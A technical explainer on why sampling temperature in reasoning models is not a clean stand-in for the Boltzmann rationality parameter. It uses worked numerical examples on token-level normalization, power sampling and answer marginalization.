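# Sampling temperature and the Boltzmann rationality parameter in reasoning models

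## Two parameters that share a formula

Decoding temperature (or sampling temperature) controls how randomly a language model picks each token, or piece of text, it writes. In decision theory, the Boltzmann rationality parameter describes how reliably an agent picks the option it values more. The two numbers occupy the same place in the same exponential formula, and some researchers treat the first as a measure of the second, so they take lowering the temperature to make the model choose more rationally. This can be exactly right when a model answers in a single token, but reasoning models, which write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, are a harder case.

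### Decoding temperature

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits are not probabilities: they can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Decoding temperature, written τ, divides the logits before that happens:

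P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The sampler draws one token with these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network then computes new logits for the next position.

Suppose that only three tokens have any real chance, and that their logits are 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C.

| τ | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
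|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | unbounded |
| 0.5 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 2.72 |
| 1 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% | 1.65 |
| 2 | 46.6% | 36.3% | 17.1% | 1.28 |
| very large | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 |

At τ = 1 the sampler uses the probabilities the model learned in training. In the last column, the logarithm of the odds of A over B (the log-odds) is the gap between their logits divided by τ, so it is 0.5 at τ = 1, 1 at τ = 0.5 and 0.25 at τ = 2. The logit of C does not affect the log-odds.

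### The Boltzmann choice rule

Decision theorists had a formula of this shape long before language models existed. Say an agent faces several options and option i has utility U(i), a number for how much the agent values it. A perfectly rational agent always takes the option with the highest utility. People don't, and the Boltzmann rule is a standard way to model how they fall short:

P(i) = exp(β U(i)) / Σ exp(β U(j))

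At β = 0, the agent ignores utility and picks uniformly at random. As β approaches infinity, the probability that it picks the best option approaches 1. In between, it is more likely to pick options with higher utility, so small mistakes are more common than large ones.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) lists three independent routes to the rule. In statistical mechanics, it is the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the inverse of physical temperature. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached it in 1959 from the consistency axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden reached it in the 1970s from random utility, the idea that an agent adds noise to the value of each option and chooses the one with the highest total.

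Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential from a slightly stronger version of Luce's axiom, in which the odds between two options are a function f(d) of only the difference d between their utilities. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so f(d₁) × f(d₂) = f(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials, f(d) = exp(βd). With only two options, there is no such constraint, and f could be any increasing function.

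The axiom also has a well-known weakness that matters for language models. Pitis gives the example of a model choosing among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann rule treats them as 11 separate options, so the ten paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability and the distinct response gets 9%, although neither is better.

Much of the interest in β comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe β as a coefficient for how rational the human is, and explain how a robot can use Bayes' rule to learn from human choices. For each candidate account of what the human wants, the robot calculates how probable the observed choice would be for a Boltzmann chooser with those wants, then updates its beliefs accordingly.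 In problems with many steps, U is often the total future reward an agent can expect from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards; *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) cites work by Ramachandran and Amir from 2007 for this version.

What an observer learns from a choice depends heavily on the value of β they assume. Suppose Ana is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, by one unit of utility in either case, and she picks tea once. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 should now be 62% confident that she prefers tea, while one who assumes β = 3 should be 95% confident. If Ana actually chooses carelessly, the second observer is far too confident. This fits the finding in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

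Multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. As Pitis points out, only the product of β and the scale of utility can therefore be inferred from choices. A value such as β = 2 is meaningless unless the unit of utility is specified.

### Where the two coincide

Anyone who wants to infer what a language model values from its choices needs a β for the model, and the operator has already set a number that looks like one. In one situation the operator can use it. Ask a model to choose between two options and to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, an immediate answer. Suppose that the logit of each letter is a multiple of the utility of its option plus a constant:

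u(i) = c × U(i) + k

Put this into the softmax formula. Every term in it now contains the factor exp(k/τ), which cancels, and what remains is proportional to exp((c/τ) × U(i)). That is the Boltzmann rule with β = c/τ, exactly. (The model may also put some probability on tokens that are neither letter, but this leaves the odds between the letters alone.)

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, express the link as a McFadden random-utility model. Each token i gets the score u(i) + τ × ε(i), where u(i) is its logit and the ε(i) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve used to model extreme values. The sampler picks the token with the highest score. The probability of picking each token is then exactly its softmax probability at temperature τ. To prove this, Buchanan and Foster hold the noise on token i fixed,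 multiply the probabilities that each other token scores lower, and integrate over the noise. The result is 1 / Σ exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ), which is the softmax formula rearranged. The logit therefore serves as the utility, and τ sets the size of the noise. An economist who studies people has to assume a noise distribution and estimate a hidden utility, whereas an experimenter with an open model imposes the noise and can read the logits directly.

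The proposition concerns logits, and the step from logits to utility is a separate assumption. Buchanan and Foster examined it on twelve models that answered without extended reasoning. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and replied with A or B. They defined utility as expected return minus a penalty for risk. Seven of the models had open weights, so Buchanan and Foster could compare their logits directly with the formula "logit equals c × utility plus a constant". The raw logits reflected more than utility. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, Gemma 4 31B still put nearly all the probability on one of them. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias by showing every pair of portfolios in both orders. The formula then accounted for 89% to 98% of the variance in logit gaps on pairs they had selected to sharpen the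 estimates, and for 48% to 71% on pairs they drew at random from the same grid. The formula is therefore only a decent approximation for these questions.

The scale c also varied widely between models. With utility in percentage points of return, the estimate was 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. At the same decoding temperature, β is therefore about 38 times as large for Gemma as for Llama. Even in the exact case, comparing two models' temperature settings does not show which one chooses more reliably.

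### What a reasoning model does differently

The condition that each answer be one token is easy to break. Many tokenizers have several tokens that read as the letter A, such as versions with and without a leading space. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of such variants and note that the combined answer has an effective logit of τ × log Σ exp(u/τ), which itself depends on τ. This dependence can change which answer is preferred. If answer A has two variants with a logit of 1.0 each, and answer B is a single token with a logit of 1.2, A gets 62% of the probability at τ = 1 but only 47% at τ = 0.25, even though the token probabilities follow the softmax formula at both temperatures.

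In a reasoning model an answer has an astronomical number of variants. Developers train such a model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning path is one sampled chain of tokens from the prompt to the final answer, and two paths can differ at nearly every step and still end in the same place. The final-answer distribution is the probability of each final answer, summed over all the reasoning paths that end in it:

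P(answer) = Σ over paths ending in that answer of [ p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token) ]

Each p in the product is a softmax probability at temperature τ, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Temperature acts on these factors one at a time, with a new normalization at every token, and never on the final answers directly. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, make the same point from the side of physics: the token formula looks like a Boltzmann distribution, but it sets the probability of single tokens given the past, whereas the physical distribution assigns probabilities to whole states. (The power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete sequence to one exponent and normalizes once, is a different operation.)

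Utility is hard to map onto token sampling. The utilities in the Boltzmann rule belong to final answers, but the logits in the middle of a reasoning path score candidates for the next token, such as "therefore" and "wait". If the reasoning has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes it down, sampling the last token adds little randomness, and any choice between answers happened earlier.

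Buchanan and Foster limit their claim to the preference a model has before it reasons. In a small check, they had four of the models explain their reasoning first. The estimate of c rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.31 to 0.61 for Qwen3 8B, but barely for Gemma 2 9B. Because β = c/τ, writing out reasoning would have raised β more than fourfold for the Llama model with no change in temperature.

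### The proxy claim and its predictions

Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) treat decoding temperature as a measure of rationality. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, they write that language models "naturally exhibit quantal response via their temperature parameter", where quantal response is the game theorists' name for Boltzmann choice. They apply the idea to multiple-choice mathematics questions and to a simple guessing task with boxes and balls. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, are more cautious and treat values of β fitted to play in games as confounded with decoding temperature. Helzner defines the two parameters separately and treats how fitted β responds to sampling temperature as a question for experiment.

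For a reasoning model, the proxy claim needs three premises:

1. At every τ, the final answers follow a Boltzmann rule, with utilities that do not themselves change with τ.
2. β is proportional to 1/τ, so that β = c/τ for some constant c.
3. The constant c is the same for a given model across tasks.

In the one-token case, if logits are linear in utility, the softmax formula gives the Boltzmann rule and the 1/τ scaling. Even then, it is an extra assumption that c is constant. Buchanan and Foster need this assumption to compare menus, and their robustness checks suggest it holds only roughly. Rewording the same portfolio question moved the estimate for Qwen3 8B from 0.31 to 0.19.

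The Boltzmann rule and the 1/τ scaling together give one equation for any two answers a and b:

log [P(a)/P(b)] = (c/τ) × (U(a) − U(b))

Halving τ must double the log-odds, which means squaring the odds. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the odds are 1.5, and at half the temperature they should be 2.25, or about 69% to 31%. This must hold for every pair of answers to the question.

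The equation also implies that changing the temperature cannot change which of two answers is more likely, because the sign of the right-hand side depends only on which answer has the higher utility. One clear reversal on a single question would refute the combination.

Finally, cooling must make the favored answer more likely. Its probability is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β × gap)), where each gap is its lead in utility over one of its rivals, and every term in the sum shrinks as β rises. The runner-up's probability can rise or fall. In the table above, the share of B climbs from 33.3% to 36.3% as τ falls from very large values to 2, then drops to 26.5% at τ = 0.5. Helzner proves the general rule that, as β rises, an option gains probability for as long as its utility is above the current probability-weighted average. If cooling makes the favored answer less likely, that is therefore strong evidence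 against the Boltzmann rule, but a gain for the runner-up is not evidence against it. If the model favors a wrong answer, the proxy claim implies that a lower temperature makes it wrong more often.

If c is constant across tasks, the value of β in one task predicts its value in others. For example, if choices in one task at τ = 1 give β = 2, then choices in any other task at τ = 0.5 should give β = 4, provided the analyst measures utility in the same unit in both.

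Data from two possible answers at one temperature cannot test any of this, because some β and some pair of utilities will always reproduce the observed frequencies perfectly. A test needs several temperatures, or utilities that the experimenter fixed in advance.

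## Tempering each token does not temper the whole sequence

Halving τ squares the odds between any two candidates for the next token. The proxy claim requires the same rule to hold between final answers, which a reasoning model reaches by writing long sequences. But the rule does not in general hold between two complete sequences, because the sampler rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once at the end.

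### What τ does to a sequence

Let y be a sequence of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. At τ = 1, the model writes it with a probability that is the product of its token probabilities:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | all earlier tokens)

The vertical bar means "given". Dividing every logit by τ has the same effect as raising every token probability to the power 1/τ and then rescaling. At step t the sampler therefore uses

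q(y_t | earlier tokens) = p(y_t | earlier tokens)^(1/τ) / Z_t

where Z_t, the normalizer, is the sum of p(v | earlier tokens)^(1/τ) over every token v in the vocabulary. It makes the new probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the T steps together gives the probability of the whole sequence at temperature τ:

q(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

The squaring rule fails because the denominator differs between sequences, so it doesn't cancel when two of them are compared. Each Z_t depends on the tokens the model has already written. When τ is below 1, Z_t equals 1 if the model puts all its probability on one next token, and it shrinks as the probability spreads out. At τ = 0.5, for example, two equally likely tokens give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten equally likely tokens give 0.1. Token-by-token normalization divides by these smaller values, which adds probability to sequences that pass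 through uncertain steps.

The power distribution has no such side effect. It raises the probability of each complete sequence to a power α and normalizes once:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Z

Here Z is a constant, the sum of p(y)^α over all possible sequences. The odds between any two sequences are therefore their original odds raised to the power α. Since p(y)^α equals exp(α × log p(y)), this is the Boltzmann rule with complete sequences as the options, log probability as the utility and β = α. Sampling each token at τ = 1/α also gives the numerator p(y)^α, but the denominator is not Z.

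*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two tokens, a and b, and sequences of length two. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9. After b, each token has probability 0.5. The example uses α = 2, which corresponds to τ = 1/2.

| Sequence | τ = 1 | Power distribution, α = 2 | τ = 1/2 |
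|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.540 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ba | 0.200 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.200 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| All starting with b | 0.400 | 0.213 | 0.308 |

At the first step, every sequence has the same normalizer, 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. At the second step, the normalizer is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for sequences that began with a and 0.5 for those that began with b, where the next token is more uncertain. Dividing by the smaller normalizer leaves sequences that began with b with more probability at τ = 1/2 than under the power distribution. The odds of aa over ba are 2.7 at τ = 1. Squaring them gives 7.3, but the odds from tempering each token at τ = 1/2 are only 4.4.

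The error here is a factor of 0.82/0.5 = 1.64, and it compounds across steps. If two longer sequences differ at ten steps, with one having a normalizer of 0.82 at each and the other 0.5, their odds are wrong by a factor of about 140. With a hundred such steps, the factor is about 3 × 10²¹.

What drives this is uncertainty, and length matters because it gives uncertainty room to build up. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, write the product of normalizers in terms of the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token:

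log(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) = (1 − α) × (sum of the Rényi entropies at all T steps)

Tempering each token gives two sequences the same relative odds as the power distribution if and only if the sequences have the same total entropy. Over thousands of tokens of reasoning, the totals can differ considerably.

Top-k and top-p sampling, which discard unlikely tokens and rescale the rest, have the same problem. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual local version of these methods, which rescales at every token, with a global version, which rescales once over complete texts. The paper proves that for some language models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) grows in proportion to the maximum length of the text. It also proves that, for given settings, the divergence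 can't grow faster than that. These theorems do not cover temperature.

### Which tokens each method favors

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that sampling at τ = 1/α draws from the power distribution. Their proof that it doesn't looks at a single step. Take one candidate for the next token and all the complete sequences that could follow from it. The two methods give the candidate these weights:

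- temperature: (sum of the sequences' probabilities)^α
- power distribution: sum of (each sequence's probability)^α

Token-level temperature acts only on the total probability of the sequences that follow each token, so it cannot distinguish a token that leads to one very likely sequence from a token that leads to many unlikely ones. Suppose token a has probability 0.4 and one possible continuation, while token b has probability 0.6 and four equally likely continuations, so each complete sequence through b has probability 0.15. With α = 2, the power distribution gives a a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and b a weight of 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so it picks a 64% of the time. Sampling each token at τ = 1/2 gives weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the sampler picks a only 31% of the time.

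Karan and Du give a general condition for this kind of disagreement. If the probability of b is spread evenly over N continuations and a has only one, the power distribution favors a whenever

p(a) > p(b) / N^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 4 and 16 continuations, the power distribution favors a if a has just over one eighth of b's probability. Temperature sampling favors b whenever b is the likelier token, at every value of τ. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution's preference helps with reasoning, because some tokens look likely on average but lead the model into reasoning with no likely way to finish. Their argument assumes that likely sequences tend to be correct, which has to be tested experimentally.

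The two distributions are nevertheless closely related. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the power distribution is low-temperature sampling with a correction for the future. The weight of a candidate token v at any step is

p(v | earlier tokens)^α × ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum, over all possible continuations after v, of the continuation's probability raised to the power α. The first factor is what temperature uses. In the two-token example, ζ(a) = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and ζ(b) = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The weights are then 0.36 × 0.82 = 0.295 for a and 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 for b, which gives b its 0.213. These corrections are the same numbers as the second-step normalizers: ζ puts back what token-by-token normalization divides out. At the last token there is no future to correct for, so the two methods coincide there, as they do throughout when the whole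 answer is one token.

Ji and colleagues also give an example in which the mismatch does more than shift the odds. A model asked to work out 2 + 2 starts by planning with probability 0.4 or by guessing with probability 0.6. If it plans, it then calculates and answers 4 with probability 0.95. If it guesses, it answers 4 with probability 0.55. In either case, the only other answer is 5.

| Sequence | τ = 1 | τ = 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
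|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, calculate, answer 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Guess, answer 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, answer 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Plan, calculate, answer 5 | 2% | about 0% | about 0% |

The planned route to 4 is the most likely complete sequence at τ = 1, but cooling to τ = 0.25 makes it less likely than either guess. Under a Boltzmann rule with β proportional to 1/τ, changing the temperature never changes which of two options is more likely, and cooling always raises the probability of the most likely option. Both properties fail for complete sequences, even in this example with only four sequences and a handful of tokens.

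### Myopic scaling and the entropy anomaly

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon made the same complaint before the work on power distributions. Their paper *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the usual temperature scaling "myopic" because it adjusts only one token at a time. In their example, a model says "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and something irrelevant with probability 0.1. An operator might lower the temperature to get rid of the irrelevant replies. But two of the actions start with "tap", so the first word is "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3. At τ = 0.5, the probability of each "tap" action rises to 0.39 and that of "close door" falls to 0.20. As τ approaches 0, the probability of "close door" also approaches 0. A Boltzmann chooser with three equally good options would pick them equally often at every β.

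Shih and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning models on text, giving more weight to likelier continuations, so that the models would approximate the power distribution while generating text in the ordinary way. With GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they used a horizon of only eight tokens because the weights become unstable over longer stretches. They tested the models on multiple-choice analogies in which three of the four options started with the same word. At a token temperature of 0, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 31.7% for the large GPT-2 but fell from 27.5% to 23.0% for the small one. These results are weak evidence that the fix works, but they don't undermine the diagnosis.

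People raise the temperature to get more varied output. Variety is usually measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the entropy of a single softmax choice never falls as the temperature rises. The same is true of the power distribution as α falls, because that is one softmax choice among complete sequences. But for a model that writes token by token, the paper proves by counterexample that raising τ can lower the entropy of the whole sequence.

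Their toy model writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. If the first token is 1, the second is 1 with probability 0.51, which is close to a coin flip. If the first token is 0, the second is 1 with probability 0.01, so it is almost certainly 0. The entropy of the sequence comes out as follows:

| τ | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of the sequence (nats) |
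|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 1.077 |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 1.053 |
| 1 | 51.0% | 1.074 |
| very large | 50.0% | 1.386 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural. A fair coin flip has 0.693 nats.) As τ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, each choice becomes more random. But the first token is also less often 1, and only a 1 leads to an uncertain second token. This lowers the entropy of the whole sequence by more than the extra randomness in each choice raises it.

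The drop is only about 2%, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real language models. It grows when the branches are longer. With ten independent tokens of the same kind in place of the single second token, the entropy falls from 4.71 nats at τ = 0.1 to 4.30 at τ = 0.5. A reasoning model that sometimes answers briefly and sometimes starts a long exploration faces roughly this kind of choice. Raising τ can sometimes lower the entropy of the whole sequence, whereas lowering β never lowers the entropy of a Boltzmann chooser's choices.

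### Can power sampling supply the missing control?

If token temperature does not temper sequences, one could sample from the power distribution itself and use α as the sequence-level β. Nobody can do this exactly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. The number of possible texts is the size of the vocabulary multiplied by itself once for every token. Researchers have tried three approximations:

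- Karan and Du start from a draft, pick a random position, rewrite everything after it and then accept or reject the new version according to its likelihood. With enough repetitions, this procedure (Metropolis–Hastings) converges to the power distribution. They used ten repetitions for each block of 192 tokens, which meant generating about nine times as many tokens as usual.
- Ji and colleagues estimate ζ for each of the eight likeliest next tokens by sampling eight continuations.
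- Azizi and colleagues write many candidates in parallel and regularly replace those that fit the power distribution badly with copies of those that fit it well, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo.

All three groups report better reasoning. Karan and Du's results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, are typical. They used α = 4, so the matching token temperature is τ = 0.25. The last column gives results for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

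| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.25 | Power sampling, α = 4 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling raised scores by 11 to 25 points without any training. Ordinary low-temperature decoding accounts for 62% to 77% of that gain, leaving 3 to 8 points that could come from looking ahead. This remainder was larger in some other tests. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, for example, the Phi model scored 58.5% at τ = 0.25 and 73.2% with power sampling.

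These models are small, and most had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which did, is the closest to a reasoning model in these experiments. Ji and colleagues raised its MATH500 score only from 49.2% to 50.2%, and they suggest that reinforcement learning had already concentrated the model on its most likely sequences. They also found that lowering the temperature to 0.25 cut its score to 41.2%, whereas Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found no change for the same model and the same reduction in temperature. Because the two papers disagree this much about the baseline, the one-point gain means little.

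Better scores do not show that a sampler has reached the power distribution. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026) found that none of the three approaches reaches it with a realistic amount of computing. As α grows, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler's decisions depend almost entirely on differences in likelihood, so it accepts almost any likelier rewrite, rejects the rest and gets stuck. Estimates of ζ fail because continuations hundreds of tokens long differ enormously in probability, and the likeliest one determines the average. In sequential Monte Carlo with 64 candidates, the number with substantial weight fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final candidates shared only six distinct beginnings.

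Changing α hardly affected the likelihood of the sequential Monte Carlo sampler's output in one test, which is the most damaging observation for anyone who wants a control like β. Talwar and colleagues ran the sampler on a MATH500 problem with α at 1.5, 2 and 4, and the likelihoods of the resulting texts stayed in nearly the same narrow band each time. Under the power distribution, they should rise with α. The evidence comes from a single problem, but the collapse in the number of effective candidates explains why α would have so little effect.

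They then tested whether the gains depend on the power distribution. A cruder method generates 16 candidates at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and duplicates them. On MATH500, it came within one point of sequential Monte Carlo for all three models tested. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower. But an even simpler method, which generates several complete texts and keeps the one with the highest average log probability per token, slightly beat sequential Monte Carlo on GPQA for every model. Most of the benefit seems to come from searching for likely texts, without needing to sample them in the proportions set by the power distribution.

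To test the power distribution more directly, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it. They could measure whether training moved a model closer to the target, but not how far away it remained, because that distance depends on the unknown Z. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.4% on MATH500 and 35.1% on GPQA at low temperature, and 78.4% and 41.0% after fine-tuning, the best results of any method for that model. Phi-3.5-mini gained less on MATH500 from fine-tuning than from sequential Monte Carlo. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B began producing texts too short to be useful.

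The collapse follows from the definition, because each further token multiplies the probability of a text by a number no greater than one. Short texts therefore tend to have the highest probabilities, and a large α magnifies their advantage. The approximate samplers avoid the collapse because they don't sample accurately from the target distribution. Gareev and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024 with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most settings, their global versions of top-k and top-p produced text that resembled human writing less than the local versions did, and local normalization led to longer and less repetitive text. Their global sampler was an approximation that used 500 proposals per text, which may explain some of its poor results. Still, the distortion from normalizing token by token seems to help somewhat.

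Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had more success with training. Their method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.3% to 73.3% on MATH500 at τ = 1, and from 70.1% to 78.5% at τ = 0.25. To counter the pull towards short texts, it includes a correction that stops a candidate from gaining weight by ending early. They also measured how much sharper a trained model had become by fitting the exponent that best relates its token probabilities to those it started with. When they varied the training objective with α set to 4, the fitted exponent never exceeded 2.02, so the value the operator sets again differs from the one that describes the model's output.

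Even a perfect power sampler would only partly support the proxy claim. Its utility is log probability, so raising α makes the model produce high-probability text more reliably, but that text may not lead to the option the model values more. The sampler would also control only the odds between complete sequences, whereas the probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in it.

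## How token temperature reaches the final answer

The proxy claim is about the odds between final answers, and a reasoning model can usually reach the same answer by many paths. Summing the probabilities of those paths can hide the distortion from normalizing at every token, but it can also break the Boltzmann rule where normalizing causes no distortion.

### Adding up the paths

Researchers started summing over reasoning paths because of a voting method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). Language models worked through each problem 40 times at a moderate temperature, and the most frequent answer was kept regardless of the reasoning that led to it. The paper describes this as marginalizing out (summing over) the reasoning path. The share of samples that end in a given answer estimates that answer's probability in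 the final-answer distribution. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token, the limit as τ approaches 0) to 74.4%.

Weighting each vote by the probability of its path lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Likely paths already appear more often in the sample, so the weights count their probability twice. The weighted vote therefore ranks answers roughly by the sum of their squared path probabilities, as the power distribution with α = 2 would.

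Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the sum in a form that shows where temperature enters. They split each output into the reasoning, z, and the final answer, a. At temperature τ, the sum is

P(a) = Σ over z of [ q(z) × q(a | z) ]

where q(z) is the probability that the model writes that reasoning and q(a | z) is the probability that it then gives that answer. Both depend on τ.

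Suppose a model's first token on a yes-or-no question determines which of two lines of reasoning it follows, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The model answers yes with probability 0.9 after the first line of reasoning and 0.2 after the second.

| Where the sampler uses τ = 1/2 | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (τ = 1 throughout) | 62.0% |
| Only at the answer | 61.6% |
| Only at the choice of reasoning | 68.5% |
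| Everywhere | 70.2% |

Lowering the temperature of the last step makes the answer that follows each line of reasoning more predictable, but the two lines favor opposite answers, so the effects nearly cancel. Most of the change in how often the final answer is yes comes from which line of reasoning is sampled. A Boltzmann chooser that chose yes 62.0% of the time at τ = 1 would choose it 72.7% of the time at τ = 1/2.

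If the reasoning has already settled the answer, q(a | z) is close to 0 or 1 and temperature acts almost entirely through q(z). To find out when that happens, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) samples one chain of reasoning, cuts it off partway, samples many continuations from that point and counts the final answers. If nearly all the continuations agree, the answer was in effect already settled at the cutoff. The continuations use the same decoding settings as the original chain, since a different temperature would give a different answer distribution.

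### One path against six

Suppose that one path leads to answer A, with probability 0.4, and six paths lead to answer B, with probability 0.1 each. At τ = 1, the model answers B 60% of the time. At other temperatures, how often it answers B depends on where the paths separate. The first token might separate only the A path from the B paths, with the six B paths separating later, or all seven paths might separate at the first token.

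| τ | A, if the first token picks A or B | A, if the first token picks one of seven paths |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 98% |
| close to 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the first arrangement, cooling to τ = 1/2 squares 0.4 and 0.6, which gives A a share of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. The later choice among the six B paths is even at every temperature, so it doesn't change A's share. In the second arrangement, cooling squares 0.4 and each of the six 0.1s, which gives A a share of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.06) = 0.73. Here A becomes more likely than B when τ falls below 0.77.

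The answer probabilities at τ = 1 are therefore not enough to calculate the probabilities at any other temperature. Voting doesn't solve this problem, because a vote over many samples returns B at τ = 1 and, in the second arrangement, A at τ = 1/2.

The first arrangement follows the Boltzmann rule exactly for answers but breaks it for complete paths. The odds of the A path over any single B path start at 4 and should rise to 16 at τ = 1/2, but they fall to 2.7. The second arrangement follows the rule for paths but not for answers. A sampler can therefore follow the rule at either level without following it at the other.

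For small changes in temperature, differentiating the sum gives an exact rule:

d log P(a) / d(1/τ) = average, over paths ending in a, of Σ over steps [ log p(token written) − mean log p at that step ]

Here p is a token's probability at τ = 1, and both averages use the sampler's probabilities at the current τ. Slight cooling raises an answer's probability if the tokens that lead to it are more probable at τ = 1 than is typical for their steps. In the seven-way split, the token that leads to A has probability 0.4 and each of the other six has 0.1, so cooling makes A more likely even while B is the more likely answer. For a Boltzmann chooser, the difference between these rates for two answers is constant and proportional to their gap in utility.

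The power distribution with α = 2 gives A 73% in both arrangements, because it depends only on the probabilities of complete paths. Arzhantsev and colleagues argue that path probabilities are the wrong thing to sharpen, since sharpening them makes six derivations of the same answer compete with one another. They instead raise each answer's total probability to the power α and then normalize once, which gives A 31% in both arrangements. Their method is exactly a Boltzmann rule over answers, with β = α and the logarithm of an answer's probability at τ = 1 as its utility.

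When α is a whole number K, P(a) to the power K is the probability that K independent runs all end in a. For K = 2, one could therefore sample from this distribution by running the model twice at τ = 1, keeping the answer if the runs agree and starting again if they don't. As K grows, the sampled answer becomes more likely to be the one that would win a vote with unlimited samples.

When answers are long, as with programs, separate runs rarely produce exactly the same one, so Arzhantsev and colleagues generate several chains of reasoning and write a single answer whose tokens are likely after all of them. On mathematics and coding problems, this approximation beat power sampling by a wide margin with Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and ran up to 38 times as fast. An operator who wants something like β for final answers can therefore get closer by combining several runs than by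 lowering τ.

### Many small steps

Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, and the model answers yes if it gets all 20 independent steps right and no otherwise. At τ = 1, each step is right with probability 0.95, so the model answers correctly 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. At τ = 1/2, each step is right with probability 0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.997, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time.

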